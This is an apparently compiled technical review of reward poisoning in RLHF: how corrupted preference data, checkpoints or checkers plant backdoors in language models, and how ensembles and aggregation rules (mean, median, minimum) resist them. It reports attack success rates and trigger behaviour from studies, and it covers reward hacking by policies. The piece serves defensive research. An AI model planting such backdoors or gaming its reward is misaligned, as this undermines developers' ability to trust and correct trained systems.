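# Diversifying reward signals as a defense against ecosystem-wide reward poisoning

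## How poisoned feedback reaches many language models at once

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems judge to be good. The reward usually comes from a second model, called a reward model, that has learned to imitate those judgements. Collecting judgements is expensive, so many developers download a public reward model or train their own on public data. Anyone who corrupts one of these public sources can therefore influence language models they have never had access to, at otherwise unconnected companies and universities. One proposed defense, reward diversification, is to train a language model against several reward signals of different origin, in the hope that no single corrupted source will determine what the model learns.

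### From judgements to a score

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two responses to it, and which of the two a judge preferred. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. They usually start from a base checkpoint, the saved parameters of an existing language model, and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs the score.

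A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the judgements. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a judge prefers A is a logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible.

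Two properties of this formula matter to an attacker. First, it treats a reversed label like any other record, so a false entry pushes the scores apart in the wrong direction, most strongly on pairs the model had ranked correctly and confidently. Second, it contains only the difference between scores, so the data don't determine how large a score should be. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the error of a learned reward can therefore grow without bound even when the model fits its preference data perfectly.

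### From a score to a policy

The language model under training is the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy tends to drift into text that scores well and makes no sense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximize

average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ base policy)

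Here the base policy is the language model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the trained policy gives to responses have moved from those of the base policy. The problem has an exact solution. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the base policy answers prompt x with response y. The best possible trained policy is then

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

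where Z(x) only rescales the numbers so that they add up to one. In words, the trained policy is the base policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by λ.

The number λ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the base policy. When λ is large, the weights are all close to one and training changes little, but a small λ turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Suppose that a corrupted reward model scores a bad response two points higher than a good one, and that the base policy produces the bad response a thousandth as often. With λ = 1, training multiplies the bad response's probability relative to the good one's by about seven, which still leaves it rare. With λ = 0.25, the factor is about 3,000, and the bad response becomes more common than the good one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally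 that the loss from training on a faulty reward depends on the exponential of the error divided by λ. An attacker still can't promote a response that the base policy never produces, because its probability stays at zero whatever its score.

In experiments at Apple on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to this theoretical optimum. Three widely used training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below it. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, while DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference data. A planted error probably weakens in the same way, which may partly explain why some attacks on reward models fail to reach the policy.

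### Four ways in

Reward poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data, model or checker that supplies the reward, so that policies trained on it misbehave. Often the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the attacker's problem. Given a clean dataset and a target policy, the attacker looks for the smallest set of preference pairs to add so that a learner trained on the combined data ends up within a distance ε of the target. The paper's bounds on that number depend partly on the size of the clean dataset, the strength of the penalty and the gap between the target and the policy from which training starts. The proofs assume linear rewards and an attacker who knows the whole training set-up, so they describe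 an idealized attacker. The framing is still useful because it measures the difficulty of an attack by the number of pairs the attacker must add. If the dataset is public, the attacker has to add them only once, however many developers later train on it.

Researchers have studied preference data more than any other entry point. An annotator can submit false judgements, and an outsider can add pairs to a dataset that accepts contributions. Those who buy or borrow the data have little chance of noticing, because a model's owner usually does not know the full history of its preference data (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *POISONBENCH*).

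Poisoning can also spread through a shared base checkpoint, because a reward model inherits whatever its starting model contained. The closest experiments concern the starting checkpoints of policies, not reward models, and they suggest that later clean training does little to remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an agent with a planted backdoor that then went through reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on the tasks rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, while the backdoor fired 99.7% of the time both before and after. The reward checked only whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can do that while also carrying out the planted action. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless training can even strengthen a dormant backdoor when the attacker has no access to the reward or the training data.

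An attacker can also publish a reward model that is already corrupt. *When the World Lies* (2026) examines an analogous attack on world models, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions and that developers use to train controllers for simulated bodies. The attacker altered only the released world model, but the controllers trained on it still misbehaved when triggered. Three of the four poisoned checkpoints looked like clean ones on the diagnostics the researchers tried.

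The remaining entry point is a checker's data or code. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests. Attackers can still corrupt the key, the tests or the training data, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data is enough to plant a backdoor in such a set-up.

### Planted flaws and found flaws

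Reward models also fail without an attacker. In reward hacking, the policy learns during training to exploit a feature of its responses, such as length or a confident tone, that the reward model overvalues. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes its poisoning attack as the intentional version of reward hacking, in which an adversary adds the shortcut that the policy later exploits.

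Two undeserved points have the same effect in the weighting formula whether they come from an accidental flaw or a planted one, but a planted flaw can be harder for a defender to catch. Reward hacking happens on ordinary prompts, so a developer who compares scores with real quality has a fair chance of catching it, while a backdoor may appear only with a trigger that no ordinary test contains. Several reward models may overrate confident answers by accident because people everywhere tend to, whereas a planted flaw reaches several reward models through a corrupted source they share.

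*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment on four reward models, including a deliberately poisoned one from ETH Zurich. Adding a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one could reverse preferences in the poisoned model and in the three others. Only the ETH Zurich model had a trigger word that did the same.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

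*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reversed 5% of the labels in a copy of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs, and used it to train a reward model and a policy, both based on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B. The attack was meant to make the policy write longer answers, which cost more where a provider charges by length, without making it less safe. The reward model came to favor the longer of two responses 50% of the time, up from 42%, while its accuracy at picking the safer response fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The policy gave longer answers than its clean counterpart on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Reversing labels at random produced longer answers on only 57% of prompts and harmful ones on 13.7%, so an attacker who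 chooses labels well is both more effective and harder to spot. A simple defense, discarding the 5% of training pairs that fitted worst, reduced the lengthening somewhat but made the policy more harmful. However, the simulated attacker could see the entire dataset, which few real annotators could.

In the same month, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested an attack on safety training in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Corrupting 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy at identifying the harmful response from about 75% to 44% when a secret trigger was present, so it preferred the harmful response more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy did not change, even with 10% of the data corrupted.

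Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the policy was much harder. It took about 5% of the data, or 3% when the attack covered a single topic or the policy trained for twice as long. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they assumed in the attacker's favor that developers train the reward model and the policy on the same prompts and never check for malicious labels. Their results suggested that the share of corrupted data matters more than the absolute number of examples, though later experiments on pretraining have suggested that an attack needs a nearly constant number of examples regardless of dataset size.

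Best-of-Venom showed that poisoned preference data can affect the policy as well as the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues added preference pairs that favored responses mentioning a chosen company, organization or group in a chosen tone. These pairs made up 1% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and just under 5% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A 3-billion-parameter reward model then preferred the planted kind of response to the original good one in 80% to 95% of comparisons, with no loss of accuracy on clean pairs. An 11-billion-parameter policy went through three rounds of best-of-N training. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked responses that matched the attacker's goal trended upward and ended at 10% or more, and 18 of 24 attacks met that criterion. When the chosen tone was positive, all six targets on HH-RLHF appeared in at least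 95% of the policy's top-ranked answers. Negative tones were harder to instill, and in five cases the figure stayed at 3% or less.

The poisoned responses also entered the fine-tuning that prepared the policy for reinforcement learning. This helped the attacks because, as the weighting formula shows, a reward can only multiply what the policy already produces. Whenever the fine-tuned policy mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples, the attack succeeded. To test what would happen if the two stages did not share their data, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank responses from the poisoned policies. It seldom chose a planted response until such responses were the majority. They recommended drawing the data for the reward model and the policy from different sources. This is early but limited evidence for diversification. The experiment measured a single act of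 selection, and the team did not retrain a policy on the clean model's choices, so it is unknown how a full training run would have ended.

Later work has added to these findings without contradicting them. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset and trained 22 models on it with DPO. On average, the trigger raised mentions of the attacker's target by less than one percentage point in one model and by about 82 points in another, and larger models were not reliably safer. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed 0.5% of the labels for a reward model with 1 billion parameters, which lowered its score on a standard safety test from 92.3 to 83.1 but hardly changed its score for ordinary conversation.

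Rando and Tramèr published the poisoned ETH Zurich reward models so that others could study them. In 2026, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested the 7-billion-parameter version with 10% of its training data corrupted. This model scored 41.8% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The leading models in the comparison scored 83% and 87%, while Beaver-7B, an unpoisoned model trained for safety, scored 27.8%. A developer choosing between Beaver-7B and the poisoned model by benchmark score would have taken the poisoned one. The researchers trained a detector on examples of the trigger, and it recognized triggered inputs from the model's internal activity with about 93% accuracy, but a developer who does not know the trigger would not have those examples.

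### One dataset, several reward models, many policies

PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset in Wang and colleagues' experiment, gives an idea of how far a single source can reach. It belongs to the open-source project Beaver, which also produced the reward model Beaver-7B. Wang and colleagues, at American universities, trained their LLaMA-7B reward model on the dataset. Shi and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, combined it with another dataset to train two more reward models, from Llama 3.2 checkpoints of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, trained another reward model with PKU-SafeRLHF. They used that one model to train many policies, with PPO and with GRPO over a wide range of settings, and to select responses by best-of-N.

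All of this was research, and the two teams that poisoned the data corrupted only their own copies. The groups may not all have used the same release, so corruption introduced late might have missed some of them. But corruption present from the start would have reached every reward model in the chain and every policy trained on Apple's reward model, even if no one involved made a mistake.

It is harder to establish how common such chains are outside research papers, but open models in general are reused on a large scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and arranged them into family trees by the model each came from. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*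 (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models at least two rounds of modification away from an original model. A user of one of these would have to trace several makers to learn what went into it.

The figures for reward models are more limited. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) assembled a pool of 27 reward models and related policies. On July 27, 2026, the two dedicated reward models in the pool with the most downloads over the previous 30 days were Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B. Both start from Llama 3 or 3.1 checkpoints, as does INF-ORM-70B, another of the five models the paper studies closely. Download counts don't distinguish training a policy from running a benchmark, so they can't show how many policies depend on either model. They also don't show which studies rely on a reward model for evaluation. Fu and colleagues, for example,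 used ArmoRM to measure the damage from some of their poisoning attacks. A corrupted ArmoRM would have affected those measurements as well as any policies trained on it.

### The proposal

Computer scientists call the dependence of many systems on one component "algorithmic monoculture", and they usually suggest variety as the remedy. A developer can diversify rewards in three ways. The first is to combine reward models that different makers built from different base checkpoints. The second is to train reward models on preference data that different groups of people collected separately. The third is to mix learned rewards with verifiable ones, which a program computes by checking an answer or running a test.

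Each form of the defense assumes that whoever corrupts one source will not have corrupted the others, and using more sources does not guarantee this. Skywork-8B, ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B come from different makers but are all built on Llama 3 models, so a backdoor in that family could in principle reach all three. Two reward models from unrelated checkpoints may have learned from the same preference pairs, and a program that checks answers may rely on an answer key from the same supplier as the training data. The value of the defense therefore depends on which origins (datasets, labellers, checkpoints, code libraries, suppliers) the reward sources must not share, and on whether a developer can confirm that they do not share them.

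## Shared errors and separate errors in an ensemble

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward sources, such as reward models, into one reward, most simply by averaging them. Averaging reduces errors that the models make separately, because one model's overrating of a response tends to offset another's underrating, but it does not reduce an error that they all make. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how many members it has and how their errors are related.

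Suppose that J reward models score the same response to the same prompt. The score of member j is

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the true quality of the response, c is the error that all members share on it, and u_j is the private error of member j. All three vary from response to response. The average score is

R = q + c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J

so the private errors partly cancel and the shared error passes through whole. If a common flaw leads five members to overrate a response by two points, and their private errors are +1, −1, +0.5, −1 and +0.5, the average is still exactly two points too high.

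The sum only makes sense if the members use a common scale. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore subtract one constant from each member's raw scores and divide the result by another. They fit both constants on separate data. They also ignore any error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Such an error can't change which response scores highest, and it cancels against Z(x) in the weighting formula for the trained policy.

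### How much averaging helps

Let each member's total error, c + u_j, have an average of zero and a variance of σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. A ρ of zero means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of one means that they are identical. The variance of the average error adds up J variances and J(J−1) covariances, each of the latter equal to ρσ² on average, and divides the total by J²:

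Var(average error) = [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · (1/J + ((J−1)/J) · ρ)

This is σ²/J when the errors are unrelated, and it stays at σ² when they are identical, however many members there are. If the shared error c and the private errors u are independent, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that is shared. The formula then reduces to Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and adding members shrinks only the second term.

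The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 | 1.25 |
| Upper limit, 1/ρ | 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 |

The middle column uses ρ = 0.39, the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among nine language models acting as judges. At that correlation, five members count as about 1.95 independent ones, four more add less than a quarter of a member, and no number of members can count as more than about 2.6. Five independent members would cut the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) by 55%, while five members with ρ = 0.39 cut it by 28%, and an infinite number of them would cut it by 38%. Keeping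 five members but lowering ρ to 0.1 would reduce the error more than adding any number of members at 0.39.

### What disagreement measures

A developer can't see the errors directly but can see how far the members' scores lie apart, and it is tempting to treat agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean from a member's score gives

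r_j − R = u_j − (u₁ + … + u_J)/J

Both q and c have dropped out. On average the disagreement equals ((J−1)/J) · Var(u), which contains only private error.

Low disagreement can make the worse of two ensembles look like the better one. Suppose two ensembles each have five members, and each member's error has a variance of 1. In the first ensemble, 0.8 of that variance is shared and 0.2 is private to each member, so the average disagreement is 0.16 and the variance of the average error is 0.84. In the second, 0.1 is shared and 0.9 is private, so the disagreement is 0.72 and the variance of the average error is 0.28. The second ensemble's members disagree more than four times as much, but its average score has a third of the error variance.

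*Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared error in a different use of language models, simulating human users. All the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. If the formula above applies, that alone would cap the effective number at about 1.7. Disagreement between simulators still had some value as a warning, but more for contrasts between two estimates than for absolute levels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 at separating valid from invalid contrasts and about 0.71 for levels. A contrast removes any error that both sides share, and 65% of the shared component was constant across countries.

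Policy training also depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a shared error has no effect if it inflates the scores of all answers to a medical question equally. A shared preference for confident answers still affects training, because it raises some responses above others.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Perhaps some cleverer statistic than disagreement could find the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, and the argument takes only a few steps. Choose any quantity h that differs between responses and averages zero over them. Add h to the true quality of each response, and subtract the same h from every member's error. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so every score stays exactly as it was:

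(q + h) + (c + u_j − h) = q + c + u_j

The two descriptions differ on which responses are good but predict identical scores, so any calculation based on the scores gives the same answer for both. The following example has three members and two responses, with h equal to −3 for response A and +3 for response B.

| | True quality | Errors of the three members | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, response A | 7 | −1, 0, +1 | 6, 7, 8 |
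| Case 1, response B | 5 | +1, 0, −1 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Case 2, response A | 4 | +2, +3, +4 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Case 2, response B | 8 | −2, −3, −4 | 6, 5, 4 |

The ensemble scores A higher in both cases, with the same spread among its members' scores. That ranking is correct in case 1, but in case 2 it rewards a response half as good as the alternative. The correlation ρ is just as hard to recover from the scores, because it describes errors. The errors of the first and third members are perfectly opposed in case 1 and perfectly correlated in case 2. To estimate ρ, a developer needs either an assumption about how the errors arise or an external anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. If the anchor is imperfect, its errors look exactly like an error shared by all members. Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors with unrelated errors to solve this problem.

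Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, find the same limit for true-or-false verdicts and partly overcome it. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they have made a shared error, which can be detected without knowing the correct answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they can't be distinguished from two correct models without knowing the answer.

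The researchers tried this on pairs drawn from 15 open models, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone exposed only 2% to 11%. Contradictions can't expose a reward model's mistakes in ranking two responses, because the model assigns each response a single number and so can never prefer A to B and also B to A.

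A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers do not. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to find shared errors among the claims the models agreed on. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time on datasets it had seen, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones. A simpler classifier, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better on familiar data, at about 90%. Both methods depend on labelled examples, which are an external anchor, so these results do not contradict the limit.

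### What search does to a small shared error

An error that hardly matters for a typical response can matter a great deal when a developer searches for high scores. The simplest form of search is best-of-N sampling, which Afrin and Shihab call best-of-K. The developer samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. A response can win because it is good or because the ensemble overrates it, so the winner's error tends to be larger than a random response's.

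Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for errors whose extreme values are no more common than those of a bell curve. With v as the variance of the average error (for normally distributed errors), and leaving aside any constant offset, they show that

expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v · log K)

The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice that. The logarithm appears because the probability that a single error exceeds some level t falls at least as fast as exp(−t²/2v), and the probability that any of K errors exceeds t is at most K times as large. The largest of the K errors therefore typically grows no faster than the square root of log K.

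The bound on overstatement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it rises slowly but never levels off. For five members with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.39, the bound is 1.9 points for 32 candidates and 3.1 points for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed nearly that many candidates at the high end of their best-of-N range. With infinitely many members, the bound for 32 candidates would fall to 1.6, but drawing about 95 candidates would raise it back to 1.9. Tripling the search therefore cancels everything that more members could contribute. Once the members' separate errors have averaged out, only shared error is left to exploit, and the search finds the responses on which that error is largest.

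The upper bound is often loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. In a test with real reward models and 32 candidates, expanding the ensemble from one member to four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for responses from one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test used a separate reward model as the standard of quality, so these figures also include that model's errors.

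A second test avoided that problem by using arithmetic questions with known answers. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer on 10% of 120 questions, about 3 percentage points more than its members averaged alone. The candidates included a correct answer for about 37% of the questions, so averaging achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which makes this a hard and rather unusual test.

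Reinforcement learning searches more persistently than best-of-K because the policy changes in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to this kind of adaptive search, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and have no heavy tails at every step, regardless of what the search has already found. They acknowledge that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses on which the reward models are unreliable. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a full training run.

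### Converging on the wrong policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyze the trained policy directly, assuming that training finds the exact optimum. In their Theorem 3, a developer draws n reward models independently from some distribution, for instance by repeating the same training procedure with different random choices. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution, and let R_n be the average of the n models drawn. As n grows, the expected gap in true quality between the policy trained on R_n and a policy trained on r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

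The proof has two parts. The first shows that two similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. For any two bounded rewards r and s, the difference in the true quality of the resulting policies is at most

C · (standard deviation of true quality) · (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

where the last two factors are measured on responses from the base policy. The second part shows that the root-mean-square difference between R_n and r̄ falls as 1/√n, because the deviations of independently drawn models cancel in the same way as private errors.

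The theorem does not guarantee that r̄ is correct. If the reward models' errors average to zero, r̄ equals true quality and a large ensemble leads to the right policy. If the models share a bias, r̄ contains it, and a large ensemble leads just as reliably to the policy for the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain "herding", in which ensembles remove independent errors but keep shared errors that can be exploited. Ten reward models trained on the same poisoned dataset with different random seeds are ten draws from a distribution whose average includes the planted preference. Adding ten more brings the policy closer to the policy for that biased average.

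Even with unbiased errors, the guarantee can be weak. If scores lie between −B and B, the constant C can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. With B = 1, this ceiling is about 7 for λ = 1 and about 12,000 for λ = 0.25. Typical behavior may be much better than this worst case, but the paper contains no experiments on ensembles to show how much. The guarantee is also weak against backdoors. The difference between rewards is averaged over responses that the base policy produces, so a large error on rare responses barely affects it, while the constant that is supposed to cover such cases becomes enormous.

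### From honest errors to planted ones

The variance formulas treat errors as random and describe them by their average size. But an attacker chooses the error and can confine it to inputs that contain a trigger, making those inputs as rare as the attack allows.

Suppose five reward models have unrelated ordinary errors with σ = 1, but all five have inherited the same backdoor, which adds three points to a bad response whenever a trigger is present. The trigger is present in one case out of 10,000. The backdoor contributes 9/10,000 to the error variance, so ρ is about 0.0009 and the effective number of members is 4.98. By this measure the ensemble is almost perfectly diverse. In a test set that doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor contributes nothing to the error variance. Yet when the trigger appears, the average score is wrong by three points. With λ = 0.25, that multiplies the bad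 response's probability relative to that of an unaffected response by about 160,000.

The best-of-K bound is misleading in the same way if a developer calculates it from the variance on ordinary prompts. For 32 candidates, the planted error would seem to add less than a tenth of a point. The theorem still holds, because it applies to each prompt separately and the variance on a triggered prompt may be very large. Afrin and Shihab warn that heavy-tailed or adversarial errors can make such estimates "severely optimistic" even when the variance is accurate.

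Real poisoned models behave this way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that the public ETH Zurich reward model ranked 73.9% of ordinary pairs from the HH dataset correctly. The three unpoisoned models in the comparison scored between 53.0% and 63.8%, though the poisoned one had the advantage of being trained on that dataset. An audit on ordinary pairs would have rated the poisoned model the best of the four, but adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences. Rando and Tramèr also found that the pairs a poisoned reward model ranked most confidently without the trigger tended to be the ones it got most confidently wrong when the trigger was added, a pattern random noise would not produce. Their attack on the reward model worked with every trigger they tried, including a single character, so a developer can't test every possible trigger.

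Some of the statistical conclusions still hold for planted errors because they don't depend on probabilities. The equation R = q + c + (average private error) holds for each response separately, so a planted error that reaches every member equally passes into the average in full. Changing the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the scores, doesn't help in that case, because adding three points to every member's score also adds three points to the median and the minimum. The identification limit also holds, because h can be zero everywhere except on triggered prompts. Five reward models that agree about a response may be right or may have the same backdoor, and it's impossible to tell which from their scores.

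A low error correlation ρ does not guarantee that an ensemble is safe from poisoning. It shows that the members rarely make the same mistakes on the inputs tested, which is useful against ordinary reward hacking, but it is almost no evidence about a trigger that was absent from the test. Two models built on the same backdoored checkpoint might make quite different everyday mistakes. A high ρ does not prove that the members share a source an attacker could corrupt, either. Two reward models trained on unrelated data may have the same human bias, yet poisoning one dataset would leave the other model clean. Defending against poisoning requires knowing where errors could come from, which ρ does not measure.

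Disagreement is more useful when the corruption has missed some members. In an ensemble of five with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.39, the average disagreement is about 0.49. A three-point planted error in one member raises it to about 1.93 on triggered prompts, roughly four times the usual level. A policy generally has to meet the trigger during training to learn the backdoor, so a developer who monitors disagreement on the training prompts has a chance of noticing the error. Averaging would also reduce the planted error from 3 points to 0.6. But an attacker who controls one member can plant a larger error to offset the division by five, so the protection depends on whether the method of combining rewards limits how far one member can move the result.

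## How many corrupted sources a combined reward can tolerate

The aggregation rule determines how far one corrupt member can move the combined reward. Under some rules a single member can decide the result, while under others the attacker must corrupt a majority.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this resistance by a rule's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs someone must control to push the result as far as they like. The mean of five scores has a breakdown point of one fifth, because one member that adds 5,000 points to its score raises the mean by 1,000. The median, or middle score, has a breakdown point of three fifths. If only two members are corrupt, at least one honest score is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it, so the median must stay within the range of the honest scores.

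A rule's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of sources that, if corrupted, can move its result arbitrarily far. In a large ensemble, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero and the median's approaches one half. If a rule's result rises by a point whenever every score does, its breakdown point can't exceed one half. This is because when two equally large groups report very different scores, the scores don't show which group to believe.

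Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, apply this idea to panels of language models that grade responses. They prove that if judges have any chance of failing in a biased way, the error of the mean has no upper limit, however many judges there are. They propose using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. For a single score it is the ordinary median, but it can also combine grades for several attributes at once. In tests with 13 open models as judges, they corrupted up to half of the scores. The geometric median beat the mean by about 19% when the corrupt grades were plausible individually but not in combination, and by far more when they were wildly out of range. The mean was better when the judges made only ordinary random errors. The researchers measured the accuracy of the scores but did not train a policy.

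A developer who prefers the mean can limit the error by clipping each member's score to a fixed range. If scores must lie between −2 and 2, one member of five can move the mean by at most 0.8 points, though that can still be a lot.

### A planted bonus in one, three or five members

Suppose a trigger is present and five members score a bad response. They would all give it the same score if none were corrupt, but one adds a planted bonus of 3 points. This raises the mean by 0.6 and leaves the median and the minimum unchanged.

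Averaging has cut the bonus to a fifth, but the weighting formula for the trained policy magnifies the remaining 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the response's odds relative to other responses rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. A response that the base policy gives once in 10,000 attempts would then appear about 4% of the time. Dilution is therefore weak protection, although these figures assume exact optimization and practical training often stops well short of that.

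The table gives the change in the combined score for different numbers of corrupt members. The last column shows a penalized mean, which subtracts half the variance of the five scores to discourage responses on which the members disagree.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member adds 3 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Three members add 3 | +1.8 | +3 | 0 | +0.45 |
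| Five members add 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| One member subtracts 3 | −0.6 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

With three corrupt members, the mean multiplies the bad response's odds by about 66 million, and the median multiplies them by about 10 trillion. The median is worse than the mean past its breakdown point because the honest minority no longer influences it.

### Vetoes

The minimum looks safest in the first three rows. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends it, arguing that a policy can't exploit an overestimate unless every member shares it. The rule's weakness, shown in the fourth row, is that any single member can veto a response.

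A corrupted member that vetoes a good response can also cause a bad one to win. Suppose the uncorrupted members all give a good response 7 points and a bad one 2, and one corrupted member gives them 1 and 10. The minimum is 1 for the good response and 2 for the bad one, so the bad response wins. An attacker who reverses preference labels is likely to produce such a member without intending to, because reversed labels push both scores in the wrong direction.

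The minimum has been more useful against accidental errors. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained on the lowest of five scores with policies trained on the highest, and the lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They suggest that wrongly rejecting a good answer does little harm because a prompt usually has other good answers, whereas wrongly rewarding a bad answer trains the policy in the wrong direction. They also warn that the minimum alone makes training too cautious, so they combine it with the score from the most confident of the five scorers. All five scorers were parts of one model, and the experiments did not include an attack. An attacker could exploit the caution by making one scorer give every response the same very low score. The minimum would then be constant, and Yan and colleagues prove that a policy learns nothing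 from a constant reward.

The mean, the minimum and the penalized mean turn out to be related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one cautious formula:

combined reward = −λ · log[(1/J) · Σ exp(−r_j/λ)]

A very large λ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. This λ is the same as the one in the penalty on the policy, though a developer could set the two separately. With this reward, the weighting formula gives each response the harmonic mean of the weights it would get from the individual members. If the members otherwise agree, a bonus in one member of five can therefore multiply a response's odds by at most 5/4, and a bonus in three members by at most 5/2. This limits bonuses far better than the mean does. But one member can still veto a response, because subtracting 3 points in that member lowers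 the combined reward by 2.8 when λ = 0.1.

For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend an approximation, the mean score minus the variance divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.1, this subtracts five times the variance. A bonus of 3 from one member then lowers the combined score by 8.4, even though no member has lowered its own score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble. An attacker who controls one member can therefore sharply lower a good response's combined score by overrating it.

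### What the median leaves to an attacker

The median protects against both promotion and veto, but less completely than the table suggests. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) detects harm in medical answers by taking the median score of five language models acting as jurors. Two corrupt jurors can't move the result outside the range of the three honest scores, but they can move it to either end of that range. If the honest scores are 1, 2 and 6 and both corrupt jurors report 100, the median is 6, not 2. The paper's stated guarantee, that the result equals the median of the three honest scores, is therefore too strong.

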